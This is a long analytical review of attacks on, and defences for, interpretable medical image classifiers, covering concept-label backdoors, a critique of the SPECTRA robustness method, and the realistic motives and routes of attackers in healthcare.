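| Birds | CAT | 4 | 44.66% | 11.55% |
| Birds | CAT+ | 4 | 89.68% | 17.16% |
| Animals | CAT | 6 | 48.24% | 13.68% |
| Animals | CAT+ | 6 | 63.81% | 9.24% |

Accuracy on birds without the trigger stayed about the same. The most likely reason for the improvement is that smaller triggers work less well. With four groups, each classifier receives about five of the 20 trigger concepts. In the original attack experiments, a five-concept CAT+ trigger succeeded 28.40% of the time, compared with 87.51% for a 20-concept trigger.

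The results vary erratically with the number of groups. With five groups instead of six, CAT+ succeeded on 67.54% of the animals, slightly more than with no defence. With four groups, CAT succeeded as often as on an undefended model. On birds, every number of groups helped, but with 10% of the records tampered, CAT+ still succeeded 28% to 57% of the time. A developer who doesn't know whether the data contain a backdoor can't measure which number works best. Training time also grows with each group, and a doctor would have to follow a vote between several models instead of one list of reasons.

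Lai and colleagues tested only on birds and animals, and they concede that sorting concepts by wording may work badly in specialised fields, where related concepts can have very different names. Medicine has many such names. For example, "osteophyte" and "bone spur" mean the same thing.

### Who supplies concept labels in medicine

According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), concept labels come from experts, for instance through radiologists' notes, or from automatic systems. The risk from tampering depends on how many records one person or program controls, and on whether the same source also supplies the diagnosis.

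An annotator who labels 2% of the records could tamper with enough of them to match the smallest share in the table above. For the 36,369 knee X-ray records that Koh and colleagues used, that would be about 730 records. Lai and colleagues point to crowd-sourcing sites, where almost anyone can sign up to label images. Hospitals are more likely to use trained readers, who are fewer and easier to identify. But CAT, as Lai and colleagues tested it, needs false class labels as well as false concept labels. If the diagnosis comes from a biopsy and the concepts come from an annotation company, neither supplier can carry out that attack alone. If one radiologist's reading provides both the severity grade and the findings, as it can for knees, that radiologist could falsify both.

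Report-mining software turns written reports into labels. It has to record "bone spur" as absent when a radiologist writes "no bone spur", and a small change to such a rule could alter thousands of labels at once. One person with access to the software could therefore do more damage than a dishonest annotator. But the original reports remain, so the hospital can run a trusted copy of the software on them and compare the results.

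Language models that can read images now write concept labels as well. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tested how easily bad examples mislead such a model by contaminating 20% of the example pictures that showed it what a concept looked like. On bird photographs, the model wrongly marked absent traits as present 23.2% of the time for images affected by the contamination and 19.8% of the time for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. This is reassuring about bad examples, but the test didn't cover an attacker who edits the model's instructions or the file of finished labels. An error rate of one in five would also make an attacker's changes harder to tell apart from the model's ordinary mistakes.

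Mistakes like these do harm even without an attacker. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) found in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* that even moderate errors in concept labels make the model's answers less accurate, its concepts less trustworthy and users' corrections less effective. A small set of vulnerable concepts caused most of the lost accuracy. A hospital that noticed such a loss would reasonably suspect careless labelling before tampering.

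The cheapest protection is probably to have an independent expert check a random sample of records against their images before training. If 2% of the records are false, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. One false record is weak evidence of tampering, because honest annotators make mistakes too. A sample of 500 would contain about ten false records, which may be enough for the expert to notice that the same findings are wrong in the same way each time.

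## Training the concept layer to resist small changes

Checking the labels protects a concept model during training, but an attacker can still alter images once the model is in use. In the first skin-lesion example, lowering "irregular border" from 0.9 to 0.4 removed the flag. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) calculates the smallest change in the concepts that can flip an answer, and proposes a way to train the final layer so that the attacker needs a larger one. The defence, SPECTRA, reportedly raised the smallest successful change from 0.46 to more than 4,200. The formula is sound, but most of the reported gain does not hold up.

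### The smallest change that flips an answer

Sridhar's final layer is linear, with a separate list of weights and a constant, called the offset, for each class. The class with the highest score wins. To compare malignant with benign, subtract the benign weights and offset from the malignant ones, which leaves one list of weight differences, *w*, and one offset, *b*. The margin is the malignant score minus the benign score:

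*m* = *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ + *b*

The model answers "malignant" as long as *m* is above zero, so an attacker wants to bring *m* down to zero while changing the concepts as little as possible. The usual measure of a change is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each concept. Concepts with large weights move the margin most, and the most efficient change alters every concept in proportion to its weight. A change of length *d* in that direction moves the margin by *d* × ‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the list of weight differences. No other change of the same length moves it further. Setting *d* × ‖*w*‖ equal to *m* gives the formula:

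smallest change = *m* / ‖*w*‖

Geometrically, this is the shortest distance from a point to a flat boundary. The attackability score is one divided by that distance, so a high score means the answer is easy to flip.

This example reuses the skin-lesion model but replaces the concept "asymmetric shape" with "symmetric shape", which counts towards benign. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Weight difference | Estimate | Points | Smallest change | New estimate | New points |
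|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several colours | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.29 | 0.61 | 1.23 |
| Irregular border | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | −0.43 | 0.37 | 1.11 |
| Symmetric shape | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.14 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Offset | | | −2.0 | | | −2.0 |
| Margin | | | 2.0 | | | 0 |

The length of (2, 3, −1) is √14, or about 3.74. The smallest change is therefore 2.0 / 3.74, or about 0.53, and the attackability score is about 1.87. An attacker who could change only the border would have to lower it by 0.67, which is more than the 0.53 needed when the change is spread over all three concepts.

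This also explains why a long list of concepts can be fragile. If 312 concepts all had weights of the same size, a change of length 0.46 would change each concept's value by less than 0.03. Nobody reading the list would notice, but the effects add up, as they do when an attacker shifts thousands of pixels.

With more than two classes, the calculation compares the predicted class with each of the others and takes the shortest distance. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already used this formula to find small changes that fool image classifiers. For nonlinear networks, it treated the network as linear near the image, took a step, and repeated this until the predicted class changed. Sridhar suggests a single step of that kind for final layers with several stages. The result is an approximation that can be too high or too low, depending on how the boundary curves, although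 Sridhar describes it as a cautious lower bound.

### Rewarding distance from the boundary

A training program adjusts a model's weights to make a number called the loss as low as possible. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the loss adds up the errors in the concepts and the errors in the answers. SPECTRA adds a third term, where *d* is the smallest change for a training example:

−log(1 + *d*²)

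The term is 0 when an example lies on the boundary, −0.25 at the distance of 0.53 in the lesion example, and −3.3 at a distance of 5. Larger distances lower the loss, so training pushes the boundary away from the examples. A setting called the penalty strength controls the weight of this term relative to the other two. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues had already trained networks to keep a margin at any chosen layer, including hidden ones, in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018). SPECTRA never alters an image, unlike the adversarial training that Sinha and colleagues used on knee X-rays.

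Sridhar tested it on 15 of the 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues had used, with 312 labelled traits for each photograph. These are some of the results:

| Penalty strength | Accuracy | Smallest change | Attackability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 | 2.196 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 | 1.736 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 | 0.507 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 | 0.070 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236.07 | 0.004 |
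| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 | 0.000 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 | 0.000 |

The smallest change grows about sevenfold between strengths of 0.079 and 0.083. Sridhar calls this a phase transition, recommends 0.083, and concludes that an attack on the concepts becomes computationally infeasible. Even if the distances are right, "computationally infeasible" is wrong, because the formula takes the same few steps whether the answer is 0.46 or 4,249.58. A longer distance makes the attack larger but no slower to calculate.

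Nobody seems to have published a replication of these results or a reply to them. The criticisms below are based on Sridhar's equations and tables, not on other publications, and a reader can check most of them with a calculator.

### The headline combines two models

The paper's abstract reports that the smallest change rose from 0.46 to over 4,200 and that accuracy stayed within 2.2% of the baseline. No model in the table achieved both. At a strength of 0.100, the smallest change was 4,249.58, but accuracy fell by 10.6 percentage points. The model that stayed within 2.2% was trained at a strength of 0.083, and its smallest change was 14.30.

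The text and the table also disagree. According to the text, the attackability score falls from 3.8054 to 0.0005, but the table starts at 2.196 and has no row with 0.0005. The text also gives 0.092 as the strength at which the distance first exceeds 4,000, but the distance in the table at that strength is 236.07. The mismatched numbers may come from an earlier round of experiments, but they make it hard to know which to trust.

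Even the small accuracy loss is uncertain. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* (2026) lists 5,794 test images for the whole bird collection, or about 29 per species. If Sridhar used the same split, the test set had about 435 images, so a two-point loss is about nine images, which chance alone could produce. The recommended model also scored seven points below the most accurate model, which used a strength of 0.004 and beat the baseline by five points.

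In the last two columns, the score in every row is one divided by the smallest change, to within rounding. Sridhar defines the average score as the mean of the scores of individual images, which would not usually give that result. For example, if one image has a smallest change of 0.1 and another has 0.9, their scores are 10 and 1.1, and the mean score is about 5.6. One divided by their mean smallest change is 2. So one column was probably calculated from the other. If the score was calculated from the mean smallest change, a few images that need very large changes could hide many that are easy to flip.

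### Distances that are too long to be real

Every concept value in Sridhar's model lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 values can be at most √312 (about 17.7) apart, the distance between all zeros and all ones. If the smallest change needed to flip an answer really were 4,249.58, no possible change to the concepts could flip it, and the final layer would give the same answer for every bird.

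The model was right 61.6% of the time, whereas always naming the same species would be right about once in 15 tries, so it must give different answers to different birds. Replacing any bird's concept values with those of a bird that got a different answer flips the model's answer, and the length of that change is at most 17.7. The average smallest change that flips an answer therefore can't be 4,249.58.

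The figure for the recommended model, 14.30, is below the limit but looks too high. If each bird had 40 of the 312 traits, two birds could differ in at most 80, and their concept lists would be at most √80, or about 8.9, apart. The smallest changes would have to be shorter than that. The column in Sridhar's table is labeled a "relative" norm, but the word isn't defined. In *DeepFool* it means dividing by the length of the input. That definition would make the figure even less plausible, because a list with 40 traits has a length of about 6.3, so the change before division would be about 90.

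Two features of the method could produce such numbers. First, the main version of Sridhar's algorithm solves a harder problem than the one in the definition, because to switch an answer from species A to species B it also makes all the losing species tie. Suppose the weights of B and C differ only by 0.001 on a single trait, and B's offset is higher by 1. Making B and C tie takes a change of 1,000, although switching from A to B might take only 0.5. The paper offers the simple formula as a faster alternative and does not specify which version produced the table.

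Second, SPECTRA's formula squares the distance, which removes its sign. A benign lesion that the model wrongly calls malignant by a wide margin therefore earns the same reward as one that it classifies correctly by that margin. In the first case, an attacker doesn't need to change anything, because the answer is already wrong. If the published distances treat errors in the same way, images of a species that the model never predicts could greatly raise the average.

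### How a model earns the reward

Multiplying all the weights and offsets by 10 does not change the smallest change, because the margin and ‖*w*‖ both grow tenfold. Training can't cheat in that way, but shrinking the weights and leaving the offsets large does work. In the lesion example, divide the three weight differences by 10 and change the offset from −2 to +1:

| | Original layer | Changed layer |
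|---|---|---|
| Weight differences | 2, 3, −1 | 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 |
| Offset | −2 | +1 |
| Margin for the example lesion | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Smallest change | 0.53 | 3.74 |
| Attackability score | 1.87 | 0.27 |

The changed layer is seven times as robust by Sridhar's measure, but it calls every lesion malignant, because the lowest margin that any combination of the three concepts can produce is 0.9. It hardly uses the concepts, so changing them cannot change its diagnosis.

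The rest of the loss counteracts this, because a model that ignores the concepts makes many mistakes. It can do so only up to a point, since guessing among 15 species gives an ordinary loss of about 2.7, while the reward for distance has no upper limit. At any penalty strength above zero, the total loss can therefore keep falling as the weights shrink, and training stops partway only because it ends after 50 rounds. A stronger penalty would push the final layer further towards ignoring the concepts, which fits the fall in accuracy to 46.0%. The layer was clearly still using them to some extent, since accuracy would otherwise have been near 7%.

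Sridhar offers two theoretical assurances that don't help. The first is an inequality meant to show that robustness grows exponentially with the penalty strength. The smallest change appears on both sides, and the inequality holds for any model at the strengths tested, even one trained without the penalty, so it can't be used to predict what training will achieve. The second is that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, for a fixed concept predictor. But the reward term peaks at the boundary, so it isn't convex, and it pushes each example away from the boundary on whichever side the example already lies.

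A better version would count distance on the wrong side as negative and stop rewarding an example once it reached a target distance, perhaps 1. That would remove the incentive to shrink the weights indefinitely. Nobody appears to have tested it on a concept bottleneck model.

Resistance to changed concepts has another drawback, because a doctor's correction is also a change to the concepts. Correcting *n* concepts moves the list by at most √*n*. If the smallest change that alters an answer really averaged 14.30, a user would have to correct at least 205 of the 312 traits to change a typical answer. Correction was one of the main reasons for building these models, but Sridhar did not test correction.

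An attacker could also falsify the findings more easily without changing the answer, as Sinha and colleagues did with knee X-rays, because a final layer that barely responds to the findings gives nearly the same answer whatever they are.

### From concepts to pixels

A real attacker can usually change only the image. SPECTRA calculates its third term from the labelled concepts and the final layer's weights, so the term does not train the concept predictor. The predictor may shift slightly because it trains alongside the final layer, but nothing trains it to resist altered pixels. Small pixel changes would probably still make it miss an irregular border about as often as before, even if they changed the final answer less often.

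Sridhar tries to bridge this gap with a theorem. It claims that if one change to the concepts is longer than another, the smallest pixel change that produces it must be longer too. This is false in general. Take an image with two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a concept predictor *h* whose two concepts are *x*₁ and one tenth of *x*₂:

*h*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = (*x*₁, 0.1 × *x*₂)

| Change in concepts | Length | Pixel change needed | Length |
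|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The second concept change is twice as large as the first but needs a pixel change only a fifth as large. The predictor meets the theorem's conditions because it never magnifies a change and every concept change corresponds to exactly one pixel change. However, the theorem does not account for some concepts being much easier to move than others. A defence could double the concept change needed for an attack and still cut the required pixel change to a fifth, by moving the weak spot from a concept that hardly responds to pixels to one that responds strongly.

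A weaker statement in the same paper is true. A concept change of length *d* needs a pixel change of at least *d* / *L*, where *L*, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that the concept predictor can magnify any change. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains why this is of little practical use for an ordinary network. Nobody knows the network's true *L*, and the quick way to estimate it, multiplying the bounds for all the layers, usually gives a number so large that the guaranteed minimum pixel change is close to zero.

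Sridhar never measures *L*. If it were 100, the lesion with a smallest concept change of 0.53 would be safe against pixel changes of length up to 0.0053, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That is about one brightness step in a single value. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour photograph by one step, which nobody could see, is a change of length 1.5.

Developers can instead build a network so that *L* is 1 by design. Brau and colleagues describe such networks, which provide a guarantee after a single run of the model. If the concept predictor were one of them, its answer for the lesion would stay the same under any pixel change of length up to 0.53, about a third of the length of the invisible change above. The guarantee would hold even if the answer were wrong, so a melanoma called benign would still be called benign after any such change.

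The only evidence from altered images in Sridhar's paper is two chosen examples, which can't establish a success rate. The undefended model classifies a black-footed albatross as a least auklet after a deliberate attack on the tail, and a sooty albatross as a Laysan albatross after random noise is added. The defended model classifies both correctly. The paper also mentions, without describing the experiments, that 73% of attacks carried over between different model designs and more than 85% from linear to nonlinear final layers.

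According to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), other researchers quickly show that most proposed defences are flawed, in large part because security evaluations are hard to do well. Their paper, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advises designers to test a defence against new attacks built to beat it, as well as existing ones. For SPECTRA, that would mean altering every test image to push the concept predictor towards the nearest rival species, then reporting how many answers changed. This experiment would not be difficult, and it would be more informative than the table of distances.

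### A final layer that tolerates wrong concepts

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, redesign the stage after the concepts in a different way and test it with attacks on images. Their model replaces the weighted sum with a compact table that gives the probability of each class for every combination of concepts. They prove that an attack never changes the class probabilities by more than it changes the concept probabilities. The model's robustness therefore depends only on the concept predictor.

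Their improved version works much like a spelling checker. A no-entry sign is red, round and has a slash. If an attack makes the predictor read "blue" instead of "red", the model receives a combination that matches no real sign. It assigns that combination to the nearest class, which is still "no entry". The number of wrong concepts it can absorb depends on how different the classes are:

| Fewest concepts separating any two classes | Wrong concepts tolerated |
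|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 5 or 6 | 2 |

In the paper's experiments, this version resisted three kinds of image attack better than other concept models did, at various strengths, and stayed accurate on unaltered images. The attacks altered the images to make the model predict the wrong concepts. An attacker who knew how the model groups combinations of concepts could aim for the ones nearest to another class, and might do better.

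The method may not suit medicine very well. Road signs are designed to look different from one another, whereas an early melanoma may differ from a harmless mole in only one or two findings. In that case, the table cannot tolerate any errors. Any rule that ignored a single finding would also miss the patients for whom that finding decides the diagnosis.

### What the formula is good for

The smallest change is still an exact measure of how close a linear final layer is to a different answer, and it is easy to compute from just the weights and the patient's concept values. For the lesion in the first table, it shows that a modest error in the border and the colours would remove the flag, so a dermatologist would know to check those two first. She couldn't learn this from the weights alone, because they don't show how near the patient is to the boundary.

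The measure treats a change of 0.3 in one concept as equal to a change of 0.3 in any other, although the predictor may be far less reliable on some concepts than on others. It also ignores the limits of 0 and 1, so the change it gives may lower a value of 0.1 by 0.4. In such cases it understates how large a change is needed, which is the safer error. Developers have to compute the measure from the concept predictor's estimates, because the labels would give the distance for a patient whose findings the model had predicted perfectly.

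Counting changed concepts avoids some of these problems. A count can never exceed the number of concepts, so an impossible result like 4,249.58 could not arise. Carlini and colleagues suggest counting for features that are either present or absent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used counts in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, a later study of concept models that does not mention Sridhar's. They flipped concepts at random in an image generator, took the most common answer over many tries, and calculated how many flips that answer was certain to survive.

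In Zhang and colleagues' tests on bird pictures, however, the number of flipped concepts did not fully explain the changed answers. The length of the change in the model's own concept values tracked them more consistently. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant concepts, which can flip without affecting the answer. The tests used generated pictures and 15 concepts, so the pattern may not hold for real photographs or longer lists of concepts. A developer can easily report both the count and the length. For the lesion, the smallest change is 0.53, and changing one concept is enough to flip the answer, because the flag disappears if the border estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.13.

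## The argument that robustness should be central to design

SPECTRA's most impressive figure, a smallest change of 4,249.58, is longer than any change the concepts could undergo. But Sridhar's reasons for wanting a defence don't depend on that figure. Sridhar, Sinha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues all supply parts of the same argument:

1. Attackers can target the parts of a model that make it interpretable.
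2. Interpretability does not make a model robust by itself.
3. The people who read a model's explanations will not reliably notice an attack.
4. Developers can make a model robust at a cost that hospitals can bear.

If all four claims are true, developers should design for robustness from the start and test for it before anyone uses the model on patients.

There is plenty of evidence that attackers can target the interpretable parts of a model. Researchers have falsified the findings behind a knee X-ray grade, hidden a backdoor behind a prototype display and planted another through concept labels, all in laboratory experiments with access to the model or its training data. The best-documented case with real patients is the manipulation of the liver score, MELD, which required no such access because the formula was public and the surgeon's own department supplied the data. No training method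 would have protected MELD from a false report of dialysis, because the score should rise when a patient needs dialysis. So the evidence of real harm is strongest for the simplest models, which robust training can help least.

### Does a concept layer make a model more robust?

Sinha and colleagues found that concept values were easy to falsify. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, found that concept models resisted attacks better than standard networks did, especially with sequential training. These results can both be true because Rasheed's team measured whether the final answer was right, while Sinha and colleagues measured the concept values, which can change without changing the answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, the advantage that Rasheed's team found held for weak and moderate attacks.

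Zhang and colleagues tried to settle the question by testing both kinds of model on the same pictures. Both classifiers used the ResNet-50 network. One turned the network's output directly into an answer, and the other passed it through a layer of concepts added after training.

The pictures came from an image generator, a program that turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture of a bird. Zhang and colleagues had given the generator its own layer of 15 concepts, so they could disturb a picture in two ways. They could add noise to the latent code, which changes the whole picture gradually, or they could switch chosen concepts on or off before the generator drew the bird. They used three measures:

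- The concept flip rate is the average number of the generator's concepts that change state in each picture. Despite its name, it is a count.
- The prediction flip rate is the share of pictures for which a classifier changes its answer.
- Decision function sensitivity is the average length of the change in the concept model's own concept values, with length defined as in the formula for the smallest change.

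The numbers in this example are invented:

| Picture | Generator's concepts that flipped | Did the answer change? | Length of the change in the model's concept values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | No | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | No | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | Yes | 0.8 |
| D | 2 | No | 0.5 |
| Result | Concept flip rate: 1.0 | Prediction flip rate: 25% | Decision function sensitivity: 0.4 |

The flip rate measures how much the picture changed, while the sensitivity measures how the concept model responded. Picture D changed more than picture C, but the model's concept values changed more for C.

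Zhang and colleagues began with random changes, using five strengths of noise and four numbers of switched concepts. These are some of the prediction flip rates on birds:

| Random change | Standard classifier | Concept model |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest noise | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Medium noise | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Strongest noise | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% |
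| 10 concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The concept model changed its answer more often in all nine tests. Each difference would be statistically significant on its own, but running nine tests makes a chance result more likely. After the standard correction for this, only the difference for five switched concepts remained significant. Even that result may overstate the evidence, because the five samples used for each test came from one pool and could share pictures. The concept model's disadvantage is small and uncertain.

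A changed answer isn't always a mistake. A bird whose wing colour and bill shape have changed may look like another species, and the generated pictures have no true species to check against. Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures on which the two classifiers agreed, and counted the shared answer as correct.

They then replaced the random changes with a deliberate attack that searches for the most damaging change of a given size. The table shows how many birds each model still classified correctly. Both started at 100% because of how the researchers chose the pictures.

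| What the attacker changed | Strength | Standard classifier | Concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | Weaker | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | Stronger | 8% | 23.5% |
| Concepts | Weaker | 72% | 60.5% |
| Concepts | Stronger | 44% | 41% |

The concept model was more robust to attacks on the latent code and less robust to attacks on the concepts. This makes sense because the bottleneck discards much of the detail in a picture, so an attacker who changes that detail has fewer ways to change the answer. An attacker who changes the concepts changes exactly what the model relies on. The three-point gap for the stronger attack on concepts is weak evidence, since it amounts to six birds if the researchers used 200 pictures, as in their other tests.

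The similarity of the classes affected robustness to noise more than the choice of model did. Zhang and colleagues started with RIVAL-10, which has ten classes that are easy to tell apart, and added ten more that were either similar to the originals or very different. At medium noise, the standard classifier changed 8.0% of its answers with the similar classes and 0.5% with the different ones. The concept model changed 6.1% and 0.6%.

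They conclude that concept layers are particularly useful when classes are similar, provided that developers choose the concepts well. That would help in medicine, where a harmless mole and an early melanoma can look much alike. But their results with a second network, DenseNet-161, suggest the opposite. With the ten similar classes and the same noise, the concept model changed 10.0% of its answers, compared with 6.7% for the standard version. Lengthening the concept list didn't reliably help either. When ten concepts were wrong, the concept model was very slightly steadier than the standard one if the list had 27 concepts, and slightly less steady if it had 36.

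In the same tests, PixPNet, a prototype network, also changed its answers more often than the standard network in all four settings, by about three to five percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ on real images and for models whose concept layer is trained together with the rest of the network. They also say that their tests do not replace ordinary attacks on pixels, which a hospital would face from someone with access to its image files.

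The best evidence that concepts can help comes from music. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) tests models that rate film soundtracks on eight qualities, such as anger, tenderness and tension. The concept model first estimates seven musical properties, including melodiousness and dissonance. The paper compares it with two opaque models. One of these has the same bottleneck but no concept labels, so any difference between it and the concept model could not be due to the shape of the network.

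The researchers altered the recordings slightly to make the ratings as wrong as possible. The concept model's errors grew much less than those of either opaque model, and about as much as those of opaque models trained on altered recordings. On ordinary recordings, the concept model's ratings correlated at 0.67 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.73 for the best opaque model. Training opaque models on altered recordings lowered their correlation by about the same amount.

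This is a good design, but the concept labels came from a collection of 5,000 music clips, while the opaque models learned from fewer than 300. The concept model may have been more robust simply because it was trained on more music. The test set also had only about 36 clips, and Hoedt and colleagues note that they studied one model and one task.

The argument is right that interpretability doesn't guarantee robustness, but interpretability doesn't reliably reduce robustness either, so developers have to measure the effect for each model.

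### Would a doctor notice?

The claim that people will miss attacks is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The three experts who looked for tampered concept labels did about as well as guessing, and nobody has tested whether radiologists would spot false findings on an attacked X-ray.

Some attacks target the doctor as well as the software. In *Jekyll*, Mangaokar and colleagues (2021) used a generative model to alter chest X-rays and retinal photographs so that they appear to show a disease of the attacker's choice. Unlike adversarial perturbations, these changes are visible, and they are meant to mislead medical professionals. The researchers considered fraud a possible motive for such attacks.

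A robust model would not help against such a forgery. If the altered X-ray convincingly shows a disease, a model that reports the disease is reading the image correctly. Forged images support the claim that doctors can't be relied on to catch attacks, but weaken the conclusion that robust training is the answer. A digital signature added to each image by the scanner would help more, because the software could then reject any file that has changed since the scan.

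A common reply is that interpretability helps people find faults, including planted ones. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and suggest that hospitals may need to move towards more interpretable models for security. One of their examples is Dynasmile, orthodontic software that locates 13 points on the face and teeth in a video of a smile and calculates eight measurements from them. They argue that if someone had tampered with the training data, the model might produce anatomically impossible measurements, which a simple check would catch.

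In an experiment, an explanation method also revealed a backdoor that Nwadike and colleagues had planted in a chest X-ray classifier. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) proposes looking for weaknesses using rules that link concepts to answers. Developers would search for inputs that make a network break these rules, then retrain it on those inputs. For the knee model, one rule might be that a joint with severe narrowing on both sides cannot get the mildest grade.

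These checks work when the false value is impossible or the trigger shows up in the explanation, and a careful attacker can avoid both. A false bone spur, for example, is plausible in an arthritic knee. Baniecki and Biecek trained their skin-lesion network to keep the mark out of its explanation, and the prototypes still looked normal. Interpretability is therefore useful against accidental faults and careless attackers, but it is a weaker defence against someone who has planned for the inspection.

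### What robustness costs

Robustness usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Sinha and colleagues found a small loss on knee X-rays and a much larger one on bird images. Two newer designs try to reduce this loss by building the defence into the model's structure.

Chen and Zhao's robust circuit assigns an impossible combination of concepts to the nearest class. Without an attack, its accuracy on four sets of images was above 99.3% and within about 0.1 percentage points of the undefended version's. In one task, the model had to add up five handwritten digits. When a strong attack targeted one of the digits, the defended version's accuracy stayed above 80%, while the undefended version's fell below 40%.

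But these tasks suited the method. Chen and Zhao generated or selected only images whose classes differed in at least three concepts, so the model could get one concept wrong and still choose the right class. On traffic signs, the defended version did about as well as the undefended one. Diamond-shaped signs in that collection were always white, and the concept predictor had apparently learned to use shape as evidence of colour, so an attack on one concept also caused errors in others. Training on attacked images reduced the problem. Medical findings also tend to occur together. For example, a knee with large bone spurs usually has a narrowed joint too, so the same problem could easily arise in medicine.

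Chen and Zhao also show that a model can tolerate too much. When they set the digit model to accept errors in all five digits, any picture was compatible with any answer. The model was useless, with an accuracy of 29.9%, but it was perfectly robust by the usual measure because its accuracy was the same with or without an attack.

The other design is a prototype classifier. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses one prototype per class, a whole image rather than a patch. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the model picks the class whose prototype is closest.

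Under this rule, an attacker can't change a correct answer without moving the photograph's list by at least half the difference between its distances to the right prototype and the nearest wrong one. Suppose those distances are 3 and 5. If an attacker moves the list by a length *d*, the first distance can grow to at most 3 + *d* and the second can shrink to no less than 5 − *d*. The answer can't change while 3 + *d* is less than 5 − *d*, which is true whenever *d* is less than 1.

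The guarantee covers changes to the list of numbers, but the attacker changes pixels. As with a concept predictor, the safe distance in pixels is the safe distance in the numbers divided by *L*, the most that the network can magnify any change. The guarantee therefore covers only very small changes to the image unless *L* is small.

Khan and colleagues tried to keep *L* small through training. For each training image, they made a slightly noisy copy and penalised the network if the two lists were too far apart. Because the penalty only discourages such cases, 25% of the sampled pairs of handwritten digits still broke the limit after training, as did 95% of the pairs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The researchers therefore call the network's robustness empirical and do not claim to guarantee it.

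| Images | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% |
| Imagenette (larger photographs) | 76.4% | 67.2% |

On digits, the defence worked well without reducing accuracy. When an attacker could change each pixel by a fifth of the full brightness range, the defended model still classified about 53% of images correctly, while every model without the penalty was close to zero. On CIFAR-10, one of the three attacks needed the same size of change to fool the prototype classifier with or without the defence. On the larger photographs, the benefit depended on the attack. Khan and colleagues think the nine-point loss in accuracy there is partly because the defended network was not trained for long enough, but they also say that its robustness on photographs is still insufficient.

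Some prototype classifiers come with robustness guarantees. In 2022 Voráček and Hein built one for CIFAR-10 that classified 80.3% of photographs correctly. For 40.5% of all the photographs, its answer was guaranteed to stay correct under any change up to a set visual size. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly, so a hospital facing a similar tradeoff would give up a lot of accuracy for a guarantee that covers less than half of its images.

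Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by 2.7 points on ordinary images, as it did on CIFAR-10, and raises it by 50 points on doctored ones, which is close to its best result on digits. If attackers doctor a share *p* of the images, the defence prevents more errors than it causes only when

50 × *p* > 2.7 × (1 − *p*)

This requires *p* to be above about 5%. It is hard to imagine a hospital where someone has doctored one scan in 20. But the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and an attacker would choose the cases where an error benefits them most. The balance also looks different for an insurer, because the people it pays supply the images. Robust training is justified when it reduces accuracy by almost nothing, as was true for digits and nearly true for knees. Otherwise, it is justified only by a specific threat.

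### Attackers have easier routes

The strongest objection to the argument is that someone who wants to cheat a hospital rarely needs to fool a neural network. *SoK: Security and Privacy Risks of Healthcare AI* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists who might attack medical AI and why. The first two columns below follow that list, and the third gives a simpler way to reach each goal.

| Attacker | Possible motive | Simpler route |
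|---|---|---|
| Patient | Move up a waiting list for surgery, or hide a condition that carries a stigma | Misreport symptoms or readings taken at home |
| Clinician | Bill for unnecessary treatment | Bill for treatment that never took place |
| Insurer | Pay out less | Reject the claim |
| Criminal from outside | Extort money | Lock the hospital's computers |

Chang and colleagues cite simpler crimes as evidence of motive. US prosecutors charged 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over health care fraud that caused $1.6 billion in actual losses. Criminals use known weaknesses in image archives and in old systems such as Windows XP to install ransomware. Malware kept hospitals in Illinois from submitting insurance claims to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes.

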